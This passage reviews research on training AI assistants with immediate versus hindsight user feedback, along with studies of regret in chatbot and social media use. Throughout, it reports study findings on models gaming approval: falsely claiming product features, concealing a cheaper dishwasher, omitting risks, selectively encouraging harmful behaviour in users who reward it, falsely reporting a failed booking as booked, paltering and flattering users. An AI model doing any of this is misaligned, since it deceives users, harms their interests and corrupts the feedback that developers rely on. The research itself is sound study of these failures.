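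Hindsight feedback also has to cover enough later steps. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the measured difference between two assistants by at most γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, that limit is 9 with no hindsight, about 3.1 with 10 steps and less than 0.05 with 50. The proof assumes that what the person wants (θ) is fixed, so it doesn't cover an assistant that changes it.

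### Buying a television from a chatbot

Liang and colleagues tested advice about restaurants, online courses, and products in an online marketplace. Each setting has ten categories, such as televisions and laptops in the marketplace. A customer chooses among three options and has an absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. The chatbot sees a table with the price and eight features of each option, some of them unspecified. The customer can't see the features, so she has to ask the chatbot about them.

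The customer's true utility depends on what she buys:

- It is 0 if she buys nothing.
- It is −1 if the product doesn't meet her requirement.
- Otherwise, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price she paid.

If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, for example, the cheaper one scores 1 and the dearer one 0.77.

The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer and served as the evaluator and the world model. The researchers used 10,000 comparisons for training in each setting. The two main training methods were PPO, in which the assistant writes new answers and a reward model scores them, and DPO, in which the assistant learns directly from the stored comparisons.

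Training on foresight feedback raised the simulated customers' satisfaction but lowered their true utility. In the marketplace setting, Llama-2-7B ended with an average utility of −0.71 under PPO and −0.51 under DPO, so customers would have done better on average by buying nothing. Training on hindsight feedback gave an average of 0.18 under both methods, and 0.12 under PPO when the assistant's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes. Foresight training also reduced utility in the restaurant and course settings, while hindsight training raised it.

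In one conversation, the foresight version of Llama-2-7B told a customer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although its table didn't specify the resolution. The customer bought the television. The hindsight version recommended the $1,438 television, the cheapest one the table listed as 8K.

The effect extended beyond shopping. The TrustLLM tests include tasks on which models tend to make things up. Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on these tasks was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after foresight training in the marketplace and 0.50 after hindsight training there.

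### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants online for ten marketplace scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a Llama-3-8B assistant trained on foresight feedback and ten used one trained on hindsight feedback. Participants could ask about the required feature and the price, and received answers the assistant had generated beforehand. They then bought a product or declined, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. After the buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating. The buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, and the regret rate is based on this choice.

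| Average result | Foresight-trained assistant | Hindsight-trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two assistants about equally at the end of the conversation, so a company that collected feedback only then would have had no reason to prefer the one that left people better off. These immediate ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the hindsight assistant but not for the foresight assistant, perhaps because the hindsight assistant's users had heard the truth and could judge how well they were doing.

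Returns are an imperfect measure of regret, because someone might send a television back without being upset or keep one she is sorry she bought. The purchases were also imaginary, and each participant saw only one scenario. Because the study used ten scenarios in a single format, it gives good evidence of how people react to these conversations and weaker evidence about advice in general.

### Why the ex post standard won

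The formal arguments support an ex ante standard that the designer records before the assistant can affect it. The foresight ratings did not meet that condition. People gave them after the assistant had spoken, so the assistant could increase the ratings by raising people's hopes.

The hindsight ratings were much harder to influence. Participants received their requirement before the conversation, and it didn't change afterwards. Nothing an assistant said could change whether a television had 8K resolution. Like the penalty rule, the true-utility formula also applies a standard from before the conversation to facts learned later. The experiment is therefore good evidence for waiting until the facts are known, but it doesn't test whether an assistant should serve a person's earlier or later attitude to those facts.

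An early ex ante standard might have worked just as well. A shopper could write down in advance that an unsuitable television is worth −1 to her, and the developers could train the assistant on that rule and the product records. Liang and colleagues used such a rule to measure results but not to train a model.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained some models with a reward that depended only on whether an answer was correct or a program passed its tests. Correctness improved, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, this was partly because the reward did not encourage convincing explanations. When the reward instead came from an imperfect substitute for correctness, the models learned to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong.

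### Comfort after the sale, and options left out

The marketplace assistants had no contact with buyers after the purchase. Suppose one of them could write to a disappointed buyer before her second rating and point out that hardly any films are available in 8K. If the message made her content with her television, she would give a higher hindsight rating, and training would reward the message. This is the reassurance problem from the earlier example. The theory behind hindsight feedback rules it out by assuming that the rewards in U depend on the world, her actions and her fixed preferences, but not on her state of mind.

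An assistant can also raise a hindsight rating by limiting which options the buyer knows about. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, one at $950 and one at $770. The hindsight-trained Llama-2-7B told her that only the $950 one did, so she bought it and paid $180 more than she had to. An evaluator who learns only about the dishwasher she bought will see that it has adjustable racks and find nothing wrong.

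Liang and colleagues attribute this failure to partial hindsight, in which the evaluator learns nothing about the products the customer rejected. They also tested oracle hindsight, in which the evaluator has full information. One conversation doesn't show how common the problem is, but the incentive to hide forgone results is the same one described earlier.

### Harmful advice that feels good at first

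Consequences in the marketplace arrived immediately, and a product either met the requirement or didn't, but many real choices feel good at first and do harm later. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already simulated such a case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A user asks a chatbot whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and then decides. Users who go ahead have a pleasant experience, which can improve their ratings of the rest of the conversation. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead.

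These users gave feedback after acting but before any harm appeared, so with only a short period of hindsight, they rewarded bad advice. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is unrealistic because not everyone would enjoy the experience, but they suspect that a model could learn which users would and encourage only them.

Another of their experiments makes that suspicion plausible. Simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs. Even when only 2% of users gave good ratings for encouragement, the model learned to recognize and encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who looked at average behaviour could easily miss this. The harmful behaviours in these experiments also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

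Attempts to prevent manipulation had mixed results. In one task, the assistant tried to book a ticket but got an error that the user couldn't see, and it learned to report that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about the booking but learned to talk users out of their trips.

Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps of conversation, but the training was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't clearly increase. Their experiments don't show how a longer horizon affects manipulation, though the researchers expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods improve.

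### Indifference to the truth

Foresight feedback can change what a model claims without much changing its estimate of what is true. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues went back to the foresight-trained marketplace models. They took the cheapest product in each scenario and varied the assistant's information about the feature that the customer wanted. The table gives the share of cases in which Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature:

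| Assistant's information | Before foresight training | After foresight training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The table doesn't specify | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also asked the model about the feature in a multiple-choice question and treated the probability of its answer as its internal belief. They then calculated:

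Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between internal belief and claim|

The index is near 0 if a model's claims consistently match or consistently contradict its beliefs, and near 1 if the two are unrelated. Training raised it by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. A multiple-choice probability is only an indirect measure of belief, but the result suggests that better information about products would not have solved the problem.

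Training also increased paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. In a regression that held three other kinds of misleading language constant, paltering reduced customers' utility by 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards. Hindsight feedback could also miss this harm, because a buyer who discovers a false claim about resolution when she uses her television may never discover that a true remark kept her from asking about a better television.

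Training models for approval from a simulated audience can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and models behaved misleadingly even when instructed to stay truthful.

### Training on longer simulations and real outcomes

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) describes a method that simulates the long-term consequences of a model's answers and uses them to refine the reward. Across several safety benchmarks, the resulting models won an average of more than 70% of comparisons with the strongest alternative.

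But the simulator can be wrong. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), a language model made initially accurate predictions of what would happen when a robot pushed an object. Further training on a truthful judge's comparisons moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes that never occur, and the robot held back from safe pushes. Training on observed outcomes kept the misplaced probability at or below 1.4 points. Hiding the conversation from a world model would not protect customers from such errors, because the assistant would still learn to give advice suited to the model's inaccurate predictions.

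Real outcomes avoid that risk but take time to arrive. *Future-as-Label* (2026) trains a model to predict events that have already happened, using only information available up to the prediction date. Only the scorer has access to the outcome. This method suits events that leave a public record, but few people record whether they regretted a purchase or a career.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to offer an optional mode that rewards long-term outcomes, including reduced regret. They say such training is rare because companies seldom learn what happened after a conversation, and a result that appears weeks later is hard to trace to a particular answer. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) likewise argues for replacing momentary preferences with measures of long-term well-being. However, rewarding lower regret would again give the model an incentive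 to manage how much regret users feel.

### Newer and larger models

The direct comparison of foresight and hindsight training used models from 2023 and 2024, which were much weaker than the models available in late 2026. The evidence on newer models is indirect, and some of it conflicts with the comparison's findings.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, at each stage of training in three newer open models: OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the sycophancy was already present after an earlier stage, in which the models learned to imitate example answers.

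This is consistent with the marketplace results. The simulated customers there couldn't check what the assistant told them, so false good news could earn high ratings. Other preference data may reward it less. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that stronger optimization increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers. Whether training on feedback does damage therefore depends on which answers the feedback favours.

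Training on user feedback can also improve a shopping assistant. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) reports that it raised the overall score of Qwen3-8B, a newer model of similar size, from 0.54 to 0.60 on a test of how well it responds to criticism and stated preferences. But responding well during the conversation doesn't guarantee that the buyer will be happy with the purchase.

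Developers of large public chatbots have had trouble with immediate ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users of one such chatbot often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and often gave no rating after early clarifying questions. Models trained to predict these ratings scored long answers above clarifying questions. The developers judged the predictions unsuitable as a direct training reward and used them only to help rank candidate answers.

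OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a far more capable model than those in the marketplace experiments. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in a small test seemed to like it. After release, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it. OpenAI believes that several changes combined to cause this behavior, so how much the ratings contributed can't be determined from this episode.

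OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help when a bad result becomes obvious with time. But someone who talks to the same assistant every day will have been under its influence for months by the time she gives a long-term rating.

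## What users of deployed systems report at the time and later

A company that runs a chatbot rarely learns how the chatbot's advice turned out. It has the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that some users give, and whatever they later type into the conversation. Researchers have searched such records for the gap between immediate and later ratings that appeared in the experiment with television shoppers. The record is longer for social media, where researchers have compared what people click on with what they say they want and what they regret.

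### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude models between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave someone "disempowered", meaning that she holds false beliefs, makes value judgments that aren't really hers, or acts against her own values. They chose these categories because each can lead people to do things they later regret.

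To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those that were mostly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since a rating of "none" counts as agreeing with a human's "mild".

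A transcript seldom shows what someone values, so these ratings mostly measure the potential for distortion. When the potential was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumb. The table combines the results with the frequencies that Anthropic gives in its own summary of the study:

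| What Claude may distort | Example | Severe potential in the December sample | Approval when the potential was moderate or severe | Approval when it seemed to become real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Confirms that the user is under surveillance | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Declares the user's partner "toxic" | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
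| Actions | Writes the messages that the user sends to an ex-partner | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

In the December sample, 0.018% of conversations, or about 270, contained signs that someone had acted against their own values. In one group of about 50, users had sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it at once, and some had been blocked or rejected. The study gives paraphrased examples of what users wrote, such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

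The ratings suggest that people approve of such help until they act on it, although the study compares different conversations and doesn't track one person's opinion over time. The ratings in the last column are also low partly because expressions of regret were among the signs that put a conversation in that group, and someone who has just told Claude that she regrets listening to it is unlikely to press thumbs-up.

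The higher approval for conversations with mere potential doesn't have that problem, and it held across topics. It still doesn't show that users prefer to be misled, because nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. People who press the button may also differ from those who don't, and Anthropic expects them to flag unusually good and bad conversations.

If developers trained directly on these ratings, they would reward the risky conversations. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a standard preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, would do the same. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and used the model to choose the best of up to 32 answers to each. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as answers picked without the model, so it neither favoured such answers, as users appeared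 to, nor selected against them.

### Regret that never reaches the developer

Users whose beliefs Claude had distorted went on approving of it. Signs of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.048% of the December conversations, about 720, more than twice the number for actions. Some of these users cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements, and some lost money or faced legal trouble. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. A developer who scored Claude by the regret its users expressed would count most of these conversations as successes.

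Some people regret what they did but never tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they would miss anyone who complained in a new conversation, told a friend or stopped using Claude. They therefore think their counts are probably too low.

Undercounting matters more when some assistants' users are less likely to complain than others'. Suppose 1,000 people send a message that an assistant drafted, and 200 regret it. If one in ten of those says so, the developer sees 20 complaints. A second assistant drafts worse messages, and 300 people regret sending them, but it is so friendly that only one in twenty complains. The developer sees 15 complaints and concludes that the second assistant is better. If the second assistant also talked people out of their regret, even a perfect measure of felt regret could favour it, as in the earlier example of reassurance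 after a lost gamble.

Early results from the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab make this concern more plausible. The lab used Anthropic's data to study how people feel while using Claude (Anthropic, 2026). Users tended to feel positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. It is unclear which influenced which, since cheerful people may also draw warmer replies.

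Researchers can reach silent users by contacting them later. *Tailored to you*, by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), cites a trial by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking with it for 20 minutes. According to Sharma and colleagues, that trial found no discernible long-term benefit to well-being. Participants could have been content with advice that did not improve their well-being in the long term.

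Akbulut and colleagues ran a five-day trial in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships every day. How useful the chatbot seemed and how close people felt to it depended more on repeated use than on whether it drew on personal information about them. The researchers also asked about regret over telling the chatbot personal things, which is different from regret over following its advice.

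Chatbots can cause harms that users would not think to blame on them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers assigned 1,400 US adults to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with an AI had twelve conversations over three weeks about situations in which they might be acting unwisely, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The flattering AI made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. A user might regret how her friendships have gone and still give the chatbot a good rating.

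Studies that follow users for a long time tend to lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Only 439 replied to a second survey about a year later, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. Sustained companionship with an AI predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. The researchers corrected statistically for the missing replies, but the correction depends on assumptions about why people didn't answer, and lonelier people may also be more likely to seek out AI companions. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends following people beyond a single session, to distinguish momentary relief from lasting benefit, and stating what would count as a change for the worse.

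### Feeds that people scroll and feeds they say they want

Social media companies usually rank posts by predicted engagement, such as replies, shares and viewing time. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined whether users want the posts this ranking selects, in a study of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

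Twitter users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than tweets in the chronological feed, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Those political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. A platform might do better by choosing from all its tweets, since the researchers had only about twenty per person, half of them picked for engagement.

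*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found a wider gap in young adults' news feeds. Feeds built from what participants said they wanted differed from an engagement-maximizing feed even more than a random feed did. Unlike the Twitter feeds, the feeds based on stated preferences showed people opposing views about as often as the engagement feed did. This may be because participants said they wanted politically diverse news and 30% of those interviewed were political independents.

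Both studies compare what people do with what they say they want. Neither measures how people feel later, which can differ from what they said they wanted. For example, someone can ask for serious news and later be glad she watched a comedy clip instead.

### Which sessions people regret

Studies that ask about regret directly are small but detailed. For *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 people for a week and surveyed them about 1,445 social media sessions. Regret depended more on whether people had gone over their intended time than on how long the session lasted. The gap between intended and actual time had a coefficient of 0.76, compared with 0.36 for duration. With both in the same model, the coefficient for duration fell to 0.18. Regret was also higher at night and after people had used productivity apps.

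This suggests that a person's earlier intention predicts much of her later regret, so recording it could serve both an ex ante and an ex post standard. But the gap was as participants perceived it, and a person who regrets an hour of scrolling may wrongly remember planning only five minutes. An app could avoid that problem by asking for the intended time before it opens.

For *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024), Guo, Xu and colleagues captured the screens of 17 Android users every five seconds for a week. Participants were most likely to regret viewing comments and algorithmically recommended content. They often opened an app to message someone but ended up browsing, which slightly increased their regret.

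An assistant that applies the ex post standard has to forecast how users will feel afterward. Ahmed and colleagues tried to forecast regret before each session began. They used phone data to predict whether regret would be above the median, and their predictions scored 0.732 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding smartwatch data raised the score to 0.740. Forecasts for only 5 of 19 participants met the researchers' standard for individual use.

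### Use that people try to prevent

A person who wants to scroll less can show it by restricting herself in advance, which gives economists something to measure besides survey answers. In *Digital Addiction*, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested two ways of reducing social media use. The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists, gives the number of participants as 1,933 and describes the design:

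- Some participants received a bonus of $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use during one three-week period.
- Some got a function that let them set a daily time limit for each app, which they usually couldn't override immediately.

Participants continued to use social media less after the bonus ended, which suggests that social media is habit-forming. The limits also reduced use substantially, although participants chose them freely and earned nothing by setting them. People without self-control problems would have had little reason to restrict themselves. Allcott and colleagues also found that people paid too little attention to how habits form and were only partly aware of their self-control problems.

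From these results and an economic model, they estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or about 37 minutes a day for someone who spends two hours a day on these apps. The estimate treats her earlier wish as correct and the extra scrolling as a lapse, which favors the earlier self in the conflict that Strotz described. It doesn't measure how much she later regrets those 37 minutes.

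The experiment shows why engagement is poor evidence of approval. A system would infer that she wanted the full two hours if it learned only from her scrolling, but less if it learned from her time limits.

### What developers have changed

In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI later said that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but it had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because trial users liked the model. It has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when user tests look good.

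In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* announced that the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. The announcement doesn't explain what changed. OpenAI also planned for ChatGPT to help people think through questions, such as whether to leave a partner, instead of answering for them. But the company still looks at whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

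*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026, found flattery or excessive agreement in 9% of requests for personal guidance and 25% of those about relationships. It was twice as common when users pushed back. Anthropic then added training that doesn't depend on whether the user is pleased. It created artificial conversations about relationships in which users push back in similar ways. The model in training wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave.

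A user's mood can't affect such a grade, but the company sets the standard, not the user. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, gave sycophantic relationship guidance half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from this training, because other things changed too. It also can't tell from transcripts what people did with the advice, so it proposes interviewing them afterwards.

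*Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that only 48.3% of the videos Meta's earlier rules identified as matching a user's interests really did. Meta now asks a random selection of viewers how well a video matches their interests and trains a model to predict the answers, which raised the figure to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and engagement rose by 5.2%.

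The new question still comes right after the video, so it can't detect regret about a whole evening of videos that each matched the viewer's interests. Meta also judges success partly by retention, or whether people keep coming back, but *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) points out that people may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. If social media is as habit-forming as Allcott and colleagues found, retention could rise along with the use people wish to avoid.

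*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) describes platforms that wait until users begin their next session to survey them about the last one. The delay gives people time for second thoughts, but the surveys miss anyone who regretted the last session enough to delete the app.
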